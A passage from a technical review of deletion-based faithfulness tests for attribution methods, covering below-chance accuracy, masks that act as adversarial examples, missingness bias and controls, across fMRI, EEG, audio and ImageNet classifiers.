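None of these accuracies is near the chance level of 10%. Accuracy for speakers' sex held up under random deletion until 60% of the signal had been set to zero. Becker and colleagues plotted the chance level for both tasks, but they describe only the accuracy from the frequency swap as below chance.

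They suspected that the networks follow the overall shape of the signal. Random zeros leave enough samples in each neighbourhood to preserve that shape, but zeroing the loudest or most relevant samples may destroy it. If they are right, zeroing those samples gives the signal a new shape, which might resemble that of another digit. Vielhaben and colleagues had a similar worry about their deletion tests on a digit network, which measured the probability of the true class. They write that setting features to zero "causes unknown artifacts in the sample", so they gave most weight to the early part of each curve, where few features had been removed.

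Comanducci, Antonacci and Sarti (2024), in *Interpreting End-to-End Deep Learning Models for Speech Source Localization*, reused the three deletion orders on networks that locate a speaker in a room from 16 microphones. Zeroing samples by relevance increased the error more than zeroing them by amplitude, until about 60% of the samples were zero. They measured the error in metres, which has no equivalent of the 1/K line to show when deletion has begun to mislead the model.

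### The first arrival at chance

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, trained networks to identify a person's mental state from a three-dimensional map of such activity, made up of small cubes called voxels. They published a revised version as Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, from which these figures come:

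| Data | People | States to tell apart | Chance level (1/K) | Mean accuracy before deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and rejection | 58 | heat on the forearm, social rejection | 50% | 89.3% |
| Movement | 44 | left foot, right foot, left hand, right hand, tongue | 20% | 96.2% |
| Working memory | 44 | seeing bodies, faces, places or tools | 25% | 77.8% |

They trained ten networks on each data set and applied nine attribution methods to every network. They then set the top-ranked voxels to zero, in steps up to half of the brain, and recorded the share of voxels deleted when accuracy first fell to chance. They reasoned that at this point the deletions have removed all the information the model relies on, so a method that reaches it with fewer deletions is more faithful to the model.

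In the 2023 version, but not the preprint, Thomas and colleagues say that accuracy in these tests can fall below chance, and did in their results, because the occluded activity "might consistently look to the model like another mental state". They give no figure for how far it fell and do not test this explanation, but they are among the few to report the effect.

The remark undermines the inference from chance accuracy. If accuracy keeps falling below chance, the model may still be responding to the state systematically when the curve crosses the chance line. Suppose that after some deletion the working-memory network still classifies every "tools" map correctly, but labels faces as "places" and both places and bodies as "faces". Its accuracy is exactly 25%, but anyone who knew this pattern could translate the answers back and be right 75% of the time. The five-vote classifier's accuracy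 likewise crossed 50% while it was still counting its remaining votes correctly.

With two classes, accuracy of exactly 50% on a balanced test set means that the answers are unrelated to the labels. The model may still be using evidence in the maps, though, since it might be confidently right on half of them and confidently wrong on the other half.

The signs of the scores may also help explain why accuracy fell to chance after fewer deletions with LRP, integrated gradients, input times gradient, DeepLift and DeepLift SHAP (the last two compare the network's response to an input with its response to a reference input). These five methods take a voxel's actual value into account, so a positive score means that the activity there supports the state. The other four score how sensitive the output is to each voxel, and two of them discard the sign. A sensitive voxel may hold evidence against the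 state, and deleting it would help the model. Deletion guided by the first five methods therefore tends to leave opposing evidence behind, which brings accuracy down to chance sooner and can push it below chance. That is consistent with the conclusion by Thomas and colleagues that those five methods describe the models better, but the share of voxels deleted when accuracy reaches chance is then a poor measure of how much of the brain the model used. Ranking the same five sets of scores by magnitude would show how much of the difference comes from the signs.

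In the movement and memory data, Thomas and colleagues estimated each voxel's activity relative to periods when the person was looking at a cross, so zero means "no change from rest". Suppose the test zeroes the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, in a map from someone who was seeing a face. The altered map indicates that the region did not respond, which the model may well have learned to associate with places or tools. The zeros would then add evidence for another state to any that the untouched voxels provide.

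Changing the fill would help to separate the two sources. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on networks for electroencephalography (EEG, the recording of electrical activity at the scalp), describes one way to do this. It replaces the signals from a brain region with filtered noise, scaled to match the intact channels, to avoid artefacts from zeros. In trials that the networks still classified correctly, relevance moved to neighbouring electrodes over the motor areas, which suggests that those electrodes also carried usable evidence. Thomas and colleagues likewise argue that fMRI networks use only some of the many voxels that carry the same information. Another model may therefore still be able to identify the mental state from a map on which one network performs at chance.

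### Rankings that use the right answer

Thomas and colleagues always computed attributions for the person's actual mental state, even when the network had predicted another. This choice affects only the maps that the network misclassifies before any inputs are removed, 22% of the total in the memory data. For those maps, removing the inputs ranked highest for the predicted state takes away evidence for the wrong answer and may correct it, whereas removing those ranked highest for the actual state takes away what little evidence there was for the right answer.

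It also leaks the label into the test, so accuracy can fall below chance even on pure noise. For example, a model might add two features and predict the sign of the sum, tossing a coin if the sum is zero. If each feature is +1 or −1 at random, unrelated to the label, accuracy is 50%. If we then delete whichever feature favours the true class more, breaking ties at random, the remaining feature matches the label only if both features did. The probability of that is one quarter, so accuracy falls to 25%.

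Ranking for the predicted class can't do this. The prediction, the ranking and the altered input depend only on the original input and random tie-breaks, not on the label. If the original inputs carry no label information, accuracy over the full test set therefore stays at chance. Accuracy reliably below chance with this ranking is evidence that the original inputs carried label information.

*What does my network learn?* (Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues, 2025) extracted features from EEG networks using only the trials that the model classified correctly. This selection makes the two rankings identical, but in a deletion test it would reintroduce the label through the choice of trials. For the selected trials, the label is the same as the model's original answer, so accuracy measures only how often deletion changes that answer. It could fall below chance even for a model that had been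 right by luck.

Running the deletion test on models that have learned nothing that generalises would measure this effect. Thomas and colleagues trained such models for a different check, by shuffling the labels of the training maps. The models memorised much of the training data, but their accuracy on other maps was 55.3%, 22.5% and 17.5%, close to chance for the three data sets. If deletion with true-state rankings also lowered their accuracy well below chance, the ranking would explain part of the fall.

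*Beyond Flattened Tokens* (2026), an EEG study of a task with four classes, used a control of this kind but without a ranking. The study zeroed one electrode at a time and measured the change in the probability of the true class. The average size of the change was 5.71 percentage points in the trained networks and 0.71 in networks that performed at chance. The electrodes were the same for every trial, so the label could not influence which one was zeroed. The small effect in the control networks therefore does not guarantee that removing inputs ranked for the true class would have an equally small effect.

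In *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared seven methods on three EEG data sets, computing attributions for the predicted class. They based their first test on sensitivity-n, which sets random points of the signal to zero and measures how closely the change in the predicted class's score correlates with those points' total attribution. One can't tell from this correlation whether accuracy fell below chance.

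## ImageNet masks that act as adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier changes its answer. The alteration can be too faint for a person to see. It works because an image network takes in many numbers at once, 150,528 of them for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If an attacker nudges each number in whichever direction lowers the score for "cat", the tiny effects add up to a large one. The answer changes even though the picture loses almost no information. An attack that succeeded on every photograph would bring accuracy to zero, which is below chance for any number of classes.

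A mask can act as an adversarial example if someone chooses which pixels to delete by watching how the network's score responds. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%, and consists of class probabilities and areas under accuracy curves. It is therefore relevant to how accuracy could fall below chance, but includes no reported case of below-chance accuracy.

### Masks trained to lower a class score

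Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for a mask directly instead of ranking pixels by a formula. Their mask m gives each pixel a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (replace with the fill). The search adjusts these values to minimise

λ Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) + f(m),

where f(m) is the network's probability for the chosen class after masking and λ sets the price of deleting more. The cheapest way to lower the probability ought to be to delete the part of the object that the network relies on.

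The search found masks that disrupted the classification without deleting the object. One left a cup in place and added structured swirls along the rim. Another put sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole. The network classified both photographs correctly and with high confidence before masking, but not after. Fong and Vedaldi write that objectives like theirs are "strongly attracted by such artifacts".

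Dabkowski and Gal (2017) found the same problem independently in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. Their simplest mask multiplies each pixel by its mask value, so a value of 0.98 would make a pixel 2% darker. Applying such values to a whole photograph incurs no larger an area penalty than deleting 2% of it, so the penalty does little to prevent these masks. In their example, a masked photograph of a tabby cat looks unchanged to a person, but the network no longer recognises the cat. Dabkowski and Gal treat this as the worst case of what they call introduced evidence. Every way of removing part of an image also adds something. For example, a green patch may suggest grass and so raise the probability of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes.

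A hypothetical linear classifier shows how such a mask can cause errors without covering any of the object. The two-class network adds up contributions from 12,500 pixels and is right whenever the total is positive. The object covers 2,500 pixels that contribute 0.004 each, for a total of 10. Each of the 10,000 background pixels contributes +0.01 or −0.01, at random in every image, so their sum averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. The network is therefore almost always right. Deleting the whole object leaves only the background, and accuracy falls to 50%. But deleting 1,500 background pixels that contribute +0.01 lowers the total by 15, to about −5, and the network is almost always wrong.

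An exact attribution would rank those background pixels first, because each one contributes more than any object pixel. As with the constant input discussed earlier, the explanation would describe the function correctly but misplace the label information. The opposing-evidence reading also fits in a weak sense. The remaining background counts against the correct class, but only because deleting the top-ranked pixels removed so many that supported that class.

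### Smoothness, coarse masks and noise

Both papers add a smoothness penalty, known as total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels in the mask. Speckle and swirls therefore incur a large penalty, while a solid patch is penalised only at its edges. This assumes that real evidence comes in solid patches and that the network's weaknesses are to fine patterns. The penalty may also be too weak to work alone, since the settings that Fong and Vedaldi list for the marks in the sky include it at their usual weight.

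Coarse masks enforce the same assumption more strictly. Fong and Vedaldi search over a grid of 28 by 28 values, enlarge it eightfold and smooth the result, which removes most fine detail from the mask. In the invented classifier, the object ranks first if the mask can delete only blocks of 100 pixels, because each object block contributes 0.4 and each background block contributes zero, give or take 0.1. Deleting every favourable background block would lower the total by only about 4, whereas deleting every favourable background pixel would lower it by 50. Coarse masks protect less if a network is vulnerable to large shapes, and they can miss small things. Fong and Vedaldi report that their method gave no useful heatmap for very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties.

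A third remedy is to add randomness during the search, so that a mask has to work on average. Fong and Vedaldi shift the image by up to three pixels. Dabkowski and Gal vary the fill, using a strong blur half the time and a random colour with added noise the other half. These steps work only if an adversarial pattern depends on exact alignment or a particular fill and real evidence does not. The swirls on the cup are a counterexample for fills, because Fong and Vedaldi's search produced them while using constant, noise and blur fills together, though with a tenth of the usual smoothness penalty.

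Dabkowski and Gal also trained a second network on 250,000 ImageNet photographs to produce a mask for any image in one pass, so that no mask could be tuned to its image over hundreds of steps. They concede that the network could in theory still learn to make adversarial masks.

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether the fine detail of their finished masks mattered. They blurred the masks, cut them into solid shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with each of the three fills. The class probability still fell quickly with all three. In a stricter test, they drew the tightest rectangle around each heatmap's strongest region and blurred everything inside. A rectangle can't reproduce the swirls, but their method still needed the smallest rectangles, on average, of all the methods compared. This is good evidence that their smoothed masks cover regions the network relies on, but it doesn't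 show that masks made without the same precautions do.

The same search can also counter an adversarial attack. Fong and Vedaldi took 5,000 images that already carried adversarial noise and searched for masks that lowered the probability of the false label. The masks removed enough of what misled the network that it gave the true label for 37.3% of the images.

### Rankings trained on the deletion score

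The deletion metric of Petsiuk and colleagues scores a ranking as better the faster the class probability falls as pixels are removed. Training a ranking on this metric therefore risks the same fault as the mask search. Two methods from 2026 train on deletion or on its reverse, insertion, which adds pixels to a blank or blurred image and scores a ranking as better the faster the class probability rises.

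*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network called AHA to draw a heatmap for a given image and class. A small change in a heatmap usually leaves the order of its pixels unchanged, so ordinary training gets no signal from the ranking. AHA replaces the strict order with a smooth approximation in which each region partly occupies several ranks. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on individual pixels could exploit "high-frequency artifacts" and target weaknesses of the particular network. They therefore average the heatmap over a grid of 7 to 28 squares per side, change the grid's size and position throughout training, and penalise isolated peaks.

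The tests of AHA used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as square patches, and averaged the results over black, grey and blurred fills. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, AHA had a deletion score of 0.138, where lower is better, against 0.142 for the best rival, TIS. Its insertion score, where higher is better, was 0.611, against 0.638 for TIS. Three further training steps on each test image improved AHA's scores to 0.122 and 0.649. Those steps use the network's responses to that one image, so they allow some of the tailoring that AHA's general training had prevented.

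On correctly classified images, insertion minus deletion was 0.671 with a fixed grid of 7 squares per side and 0.710 with 28. This increase is hard to interpret, because finer squares may let the mask follow the object's outline more closely or may make it a more effective adversarial example.

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) did train on individual pixels. Their method, Ra-NEM, attaches a small masking network to a classifier with fixed weights. Each training step keeps the top k pixels, for a random k, and fills the rest with zeros, noise or blur. Training rewards the masking network if the probability of the predicted class stays high. In the invented classifier, it would take fewer favourable background pixels than object pixels to keep that probability high, so training on keeping pixels has the same weakness as training on deleting them.

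Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494, the highest of nine methods, although it ranked fifth on one classifier, VGG16. On ResNet-50, zeroing pixels in Ra-NEM's order changed the predicted class after an average of 16.8% of the image had been removed, compared with 24.2% for RISE. Either a better explanation or a better adversarial attack would change the class earlier.

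Both groups ran further checks. They differ in how well they could expose an adversarial ranking:

| Check | Result | Could an adversarial ranking pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the classifier's weights and compare heatmaps | Ra-NEM: average correlation of 0.051 with the originals | Yes. It also depends on the weights |
| Train with noise fills only, test with zeros and blur | Ra-NEM on ConvNeXt: 0.465, against 0.468 when trained with all three fills | Yes, if it works by removing favourable pixels |
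| Add slight noise to the image | Ra-NEM: the most stable heatmaps on average | Less easily, if the pattern depends on fine detail |
| Compare heatmaps with object outlines | AHA: overlap of 0.667, where 1 is perfect | Only if the pattern lies mostly inside the object |
| Use the heatmaps on another classifier | AHA: 0.650, against 0.715 for heatmaps trained on that classifier | Only if the classifiers share the weakness |

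The last of these checks is the most informative. Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA on a transformer with 32-pixel patches and tested its heatmaps on one with 16-pixel patches. AHA lost a modest 9%, while MDA, a rival method that optimises the ranking separately for each image, lost 24%. MDA's larger loss would be expected if optimising for each image exploits more of a particular network's quirks. But MDA ranks whole patches, so some of its loss may come from the mismatch in patch size.

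Schinagl and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They fine-tuned a transformer on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle. AHA, trained on the original transformer, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. After a few steps of training on the image with the fine-tuned transformer, AHA's heatmap moved towards the circle. The method can therefore find a real cue that was absent from its original training. It might still produce adversarial patterns on other images without such a convenient cue.

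### Masks borrowed from other images

*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) also applies the borrowed-mask control from the two small classifiers to photographs, because scattered deletions tend to ruin a network's performance wherever they fall. The procedure uses an image's heatmap to delete pixels until the predicted class changes, and records how much of the image's signal has been removed. It then repeats the test on the same image with heatmaps that the same method produced for other images, since these heatmaps have similar textures and values. The difference between the two results measures how closely the heatmap fits its own image. Grabska-Barwińska recommends comparing methods image by image, because the size of the object strongly affects how much deletion it takes to change the predicted class.

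Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Deep Neural Networks*, used borrowed masks to derive a numerical limit on artefacts. They used ResNet-50 and the ImageNet validation images, replacing pixels with a blur of radius 14, strong enough to reduce a photograph to a colour gradient. They chose that radius because accuracy falls to about zero when the whole image is blurred.

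ImageNet objects tend to be near the centre, so the most important pixels of one photograph often cover the object in another. Borrowing a mask from another photograph was therefore not a sufficient control, and Brocki and Chung also shifted each borrowed mask by 10 to 100 pixels in both directions, wrapping whatever left one edge around to the opposite edge. After the shift, blurring the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked pixels lowered accuracy by almost the same amount.

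Their calculation uses two areas. F is the area between the original accuracy and the accuracy curve when the most important pixels go first, up to a chosen share of the image. U is the same area when the least important go first. Each has a part due to lost information and a part due to artefacts:

F = F_I + F_A and U = U_I + U_A.

The aim is to limit F_A, and the argument has three steps.

1. Deleting pixels can't add information, so U_I is at least zero and U_A is at most U.
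2. A borrowed, shifted mask has no relation to the image. Its top and bottom pixels should remove equal amounts of information, which cancel when one area is subtracted from the other. Writing s for these masks, Fˢ − Uˢ ≈ F_Aˢ − U_Aˢ.
3. Artefacts are assumed to be about as strong with borrowed masks as with an image's own mask. Then F_A ≈ (Fˢ − Uˢ) + U_A.

F_A is therefore at most δ = max(Fˢ − Uˢ, 0) + U. Brocki and Chung take U and Uˢ from the ranking with the smallest U, which tightens this limit. If artefacts never raise accuracy, the part of F due to lost information lies between F − δ and F.

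The table gives these intervals, with all values multiplied by 100. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over images between a black one and the original. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and its squared version squares each gradient before averaging.

| Ranking | F, up to 20% blurred | Interval for F_I | F, up to 40% blurred | Interval for F_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
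| Gradient | 3.8 | 3.4 to 3.8 | 12.6 | 10.9 to 12.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 4.5 to 4.8 | 14.8 | 13.2 to 14.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 5.8 to 6.0 | 17.3 | 16.3 to 17.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 5.5 to 5.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 to 16.8 |
| Random | 2.1 | 1.3 to 2.1 | 8.1 | 5.1 to 8.1 |

For SmoothGrad, a value of 6.0 means accuracy was 30 percentage points lower, on average, as blurring increased from none to 20% of pixels. Artefacts could account for at most one of those points. Brocki and Chung conclude that artefacts are small enough for the test to rank methods without retraining the network. All four methods beat random order, even when the bottom of each method's interval is compared with the top of the interval for random order. The two versions of SmoothGrad are too close to tell apart at 40%.

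Artefacts could make up 38% of F in the first range for random order, by far the largest share, compared with 3% for SmoothGrad. Comparing a good ranking with random deletion may therefore understate how much better the ranking is at removing information, because the random mask itself does more damage.

Brocki and Chung were unsure about step 3, so they compared their results with a test proposed by Dabkowski and Gal. It crops the image to the smallest rectangle containing the top-ranked pixels, enlarges the crop and checks whether the network still recognises the object. No pixels need filling, so masking can't add a pattern to the image. All four methods again beat random order, though squared SmoothGrad now came clearly first. This is weaker support than it looks, because the crop test mostly ranked the methods by the size of their rectangles. When the crop had to contain the top 20%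 of pixels, the gradient's rectangle kept 81% of the image, and the average class probability was 0.617, close to the original 0.621. The other methods' probabilities were nearly as high.

### A tailored pattern passes the control

The argument could fail at step 3. Brocki and Chung justify this step by saying that the artefacts are not specific to an image, unlike adversarial ones, which come from an optimisation procedure. But if a mask does contain a pattern tailored to its image, the pattern loses its effect when the mask is moved to another image. The borrowed mask then does little damage, so δ is small and the calculation attributes the whole loss of accuracy to removed information.

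The invented classifier shows how large the error can be. Its 1,500 top-ranked pixels all lie in the background and carry no information about the label. The table compares several controls.

| Test | Average total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 1,500 top-ranked pixels | −5 | 0% |
| Fill the same pixels with random background values | −5 | 0% |
| Use another image's mask, shifted | about 9 | 100% |
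| Rank by size of contribution, ignoring sign | 10 | 100% |
| Delete the same number of pixels as 15 top-ranked blocks | 4 | 100% |
| Give the altered images to a second network with unrelated background weights | 10 | 100% |

The borrowed mask leaves accuracy at 100%, and so does deleting the lowest-ranked pixels, which count against the correct class. Both parts of δ are therefore zero, so Brocki and Chung's interval would shrink to a single value. By that measure, lost information would account for the entire fall in accuracy, even though the object is intact.

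Their own results are probably safer than this example suggests, because they summed the absolute values of the scores across colour channels. As with the five votes, discarding the signs stops the deletions from mostly pushing the score one way, and in the invented classifier this alone restores accuracy to 100%. The assumption is much less safe for signed rankings and for rankings trained on the deletion score. A borrowed mask can show that a heatmap is specific to its image, but it can't distinguish real evidence from an adversarial pattern, since both are specific to the image.

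Changing the fill, another control in the table, would expose a mask that relies on, for example, the sharp contrast between black patches and a bright sky. It doesn't help here, because the damage comes from removing favourable pixels, and any neutral fill removes them. Deleting larger blocks does help, because the background contributions cancel within each block. Even then, accuracy can fall below chance once all 25 object blocks are gone, because the test starts to delete the background blocks that favour the correct class and the remaining total tends to be negative. A researcher would therefore need to check when accuracy fell below chance as well as how far it fell.

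Testing the same altered images on a second network, trained separately from a different random start, comes closest to showing whether the mask removed the object or exploited a quirk of the first network. Both networks should do badly if the deleted pixels contained the object, but the second should do well if the mask exploited a quirk of the first. The pixels should not be ranked again or the mask refined for the second network.

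It can still fail in both directions. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others trained on the same data, so a shared failure doesn't prove that the mask removed the object. In the invented classifier, suppose a share p of the background pixels push the second network in the same direction as the first. Its average total after deletion is

10 − 15(2p − 1),

which turns negative when p exceeds 5/6. Two networks with very similar quirks would both be wrong, and the control would miss the problem. Conversely, two networks may rely on different genuine cues, such as a dog's ears and its muzzle. Deleting the ears would then fool only one of them. Networks with different designs and training data are less likely to share quirks, but also less likely to share cues. The transfer between transformers by Schinagl and colleagues is open to the first objection, since the two differ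 mainly in patch size.

### Random maps and changes of one brightness level

If the shape of a mask causes much of the drop in accuracy, a meaningless heatmap should sometimes score well. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) tested this in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* using two heatmaps that don't depend on the network (random noise and the output of an edge detector). They compared these with 14 attribution methods on five networks and three image datasets (ImageNet, photographs of pets and chest X-rays).

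The random map's average deletion score was 0.302, better than Grad-CAM's 0.310 and the scores of seven other methods. Deletion ranked the random map last in only 2 of the 15 combinations of network and collection, while insertion into a blurred image ranked it last in 12. The averages vary a lot between combinations, so the small gap between the random map and Grad-CAM means little by itself, but a sound test should have shown Grad-CAM scoring much better.

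The shapes of the masks probably explain this. A random map scatters its deletions and breaks up texture across the whole image, while Grad-CAM deletes a few solid regions. This agrees with the large artefact limit that Brocki and Chung found for random order. A noisy heatmap can therefore score better than a smooth one without being a better explanation. To compare them fairly, one could measure each against borrowed masks with the same texture, as Grabska-Barwińska did, or delete blocks of the same size for both.

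In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues had already tested the consistency of such scores with reliability measures from psychological testing and found that rankings of methods could be untrustworthy. Møller and colleagues cite their work for three sources of variation: the fill, the number of deletion steps, and whether deletion starts with the highest or lowest scores. Nieradzik and colleagues measured consistency as the agreement between rankings of methods across their 15 combinations, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Deletion averaged 0.24 and insertion into a blurred image 0.43. A metric that repeats the same error on every network would also be consistent, so high agreement alone would not have shown that the rankings were correct.

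Nieradzik and colleagues propose replacing pixel deletion with an explicit adversarial attack. They change every pixel value by one brightness level out of 255, up or down, in the direction that makes the correct class less likely, so the images stay very close to real ones. Then they undo the changes in the order the heatmap ranks the pixels and measure how quickly the class probability recovers. On the chest X-rays, the one-step attack succeeded for 95.8% of images, and a version with several steps succeeded for all of them. The new metric ranked the random map last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations, and its rankings agreed better, at 0.47.

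However, it measures something narrower than importance. The network behaves almost like a linear function for such small changes. If gᵢ is the rate at which the network's error grows with pixel i, the attack raises the error by about (1/255) × |gᵢ| through that pixel, and undoing the change lowers it by the same amount. The best order is therefore close to a ranking by gradient size. Consistent with this, SmoothGrad (0.562) and the plain gradient (0.544) have the highest averages, and every other method is below 0.5. A high score shows that a heatmap finds the pixels through which a faint attack works best. In the invented classifier with equally bright pixels, those would be the background pixels, and the object would again rank last.

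## Blank patches and fill values in image classifiers

A tailored mask causes an error on one particular image, but blank patches can also cause errors more generally. A convolutional network slides small filters across the whole image, so something has to fill the deleted squares. If the fill resembles a class, the network may predict that class whatever the rest of the picture contains. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this tendency missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*.

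Missingness bias lowers accuracy without removing evidence, so it is an obvious candidate explanation if the below-chance result is an artefact. But a general pull towards one class can't by itself take accuracy below chance on a balanced test set, because that requires errors that depend on the true label.

### Flatworms that become crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed some of them. For ResNet-50, they painted the removed squares black. A transformer needs no fill because it turns each square into a token (a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position), and its later layers accept any number of tokens. For ViT-S, they therefore dropped the tokens of the removed squares.

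One example is a photograph of a flatworm with some squares blacked out. ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. ViT-S classified it as a flatworm every time but one, when it predicted "sea slug".

The same pattern appeared across the whole set. With half the squares blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S's stayed spread roughly evenly across the classes. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient squares were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the old ones. When ViT-S's prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

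Changing the fill helped little. The data set's average colour, one random colour per image and a random colour per pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly tell what a fully blurred photograph showed. Larger squares, up to 56 pixels wide, also reduced the bias but did not remove it.

This bias can make a deletion test useless for comparing explanations. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, an attribution method that randomly switches off regions of an image and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. They deleted the regions that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50, then repeated the test with LIME rankings from a second ResNet-50, rankings from ViT-S and random rankings. All four changed ResNet-50's answers at about the same rate. When they tested ViT-S by dropping tokens, its own ranking changed its answers the most and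 the random ranking had little effect. Training ResNet-50 on images with half the squares black also made its own ranking stand out.

Some wrong answers are more plausible than "maze". *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which ResNet-50 assigned partly masked photographs to plausible but incorrect classes, while transformers that discarded the masked tokens classified the same photographs correctly. Plausible errors matter more for below-chance accuracy because which class is plausible depends on the true class.

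### Why a collapse stops at chance

Suppose a network has two classes, A and B, and classifies every blanked input as B. Its accuracy is 50% on a balanced test set. If the test set has 90 A's for every 10 B's, its accuracy is 10%, which is also the correct chance level for always answering B.

The table compares collapse with other patterns of error. The chance level in the last column uses the actual shares of labels and predictions, as before.

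| Answers on blanked inputs | Right on A | Right on B | Accuracy, 50 A to 50 B | Accuracy, 90 A to 10 B | Chance, 90 A to 10 B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Mostly B | 20% | 90% | 55% | 27% | 25.2% |
| Mostly B, with B's also misread | 10% | 60% | 35% | 15% | 20.4% |
| A and B exchanged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |

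Only the last two rows are below chance, and in both the network gives the answer B more often to A's than to B's.

A partial pull towards one class can't produce that pattern unless the remaining content already points the wrong way. Say the network answers A when a score s is above zero, and blank patches subtract a fixed amount t from every score. Balanced accuracy is then

½P(s > t | A) + ½P(s ≤ t | B) = ½ + ½[P(s > t | A) − P(s > t | B)].

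This is below one half only if B's exceed the threshold more often than A's do.

With more classes, the same limit holds for a model whose scores correctly measure how well each class fits the blanked input. If a bias adds a constant to each class's score, and m is the class with the largest constant, then whenever the model answers another class, that class must fit the input at least as well as m does. The model therefore does no worse than one that always answers m, which is right 1/K of the time. Real networks' scores are less orderly, so this limit is only a guide to the effect of a simple bias and may not hold for ResNet-50.

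Accuracy can also be misleading when the test set covers only some of the network's classes. If the test set has ten ImageNet classes and the network labels every blanked image "maze", which is not one of the ten, accuracy is 0% even though the network has only collapsed to a single prediction.

Two simple checks reveal a collapse, in which the network gives nearly every input the same answer. The first is the confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class receives each answer. In a collapse, nearly all the counts lie in one column. Dividing each row by its total and averaging the diagonal gives the balanced accuracy, which is below chance only when the divided diagonal entries add up to less than 1. The second is the class the network assigns to a fully blank input. If most errors in the deletion test go to that class, the fill probably explains much of the fall in accuracy. If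 the errors go to different classes for different labels, a single bias towards the blank input's class can't explain them.

A network that classifies images with scattered squares as mazes may give a fully black image a different label, because that image contains no squares. So the researcher should also apply the test's masks to images without an object, such as plain textures.

Scoring each class separately also helps, because a single average over all images could hide one class at 100% and another at zero. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, summarises its deletion curves class by class before averaging them.

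### A linear correction to the scores

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias by how far blanking shifts the overall mix of answers. Let pₖ be the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class k, and qₖ the share after each feature has been blanked independently with a given probability. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two mixes,

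Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ),

which is zero when they are the same. If a model divides intact inputs evenly between two classes and assigns every blanked input to one of them, the bias is ln 2, or 0.69.

This measure of bias can't show whether accuracy is below chance. If blanking makes a model answer A for every B and B for every A on a balanced set, accuracy is 0%, but half its answers are still A and half are B, so the bias is zero. If the model instead collapses to giving the same answer for every image, the bias is large but accuracy is at chance.

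In the paper's main example, a transformer correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. When irrelevant regions are blacked out, it classifies the scan as healthy, although the tumour is still visible. The bias towards "healthy" persists even when the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, are left intact. The data set has three classes for types of tumour and one for no tumour. If the four classes were equally common and predictions were scored only as "tumour" or "healthy", a model that classified every scan as healthy would be 25% accurate, which could easily be mistaken for below-chance performance.

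Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model alone and adjusts its logits, the raw scores from which it computes class probabilities. It replaces the list of logits z with

Wz + b,

where W is a square table of weights and b a list of constants. Sridhar and colleagues fit W and b so that the corrected answer on a blanked input matches the model's own answer on the intact one. The fitting problem is convex, so any minimum that the search finds is as good as any other. A model with four classes needs only 20 numbers. One with 1,000 classes needs about a million, and for such cases they suggest using only the diagonal of W to avoid overfitting. They also recommend a separate correction for each level of blanking, because the bias varies with how much is missing.

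The tests of MCal covered eight medical data sets. The table lists each data set with the bias that remained after further training the model on blanked inputs, a remedy that takes more computation than MCal.

| Data | Model | Fill | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Vision transformer | Black squares | 0.0007 |
| Chest X-rays | Vision transformer | Black squares | 0.027 |
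| Breast tissue slides | Vision transformer | Black squares | 0.022 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | Llama-3.1-8B | Placeholder word | 0.170 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | Llama-3.1-8B | Placeholder word | 0.152 |
| PhysioNet (patient records) | Decision trees | Mean value | 0.006 |
| Breast cancer measurements | Decision trees | Mean value | 0.006 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | Decision trees | Mean value | 0.007 |

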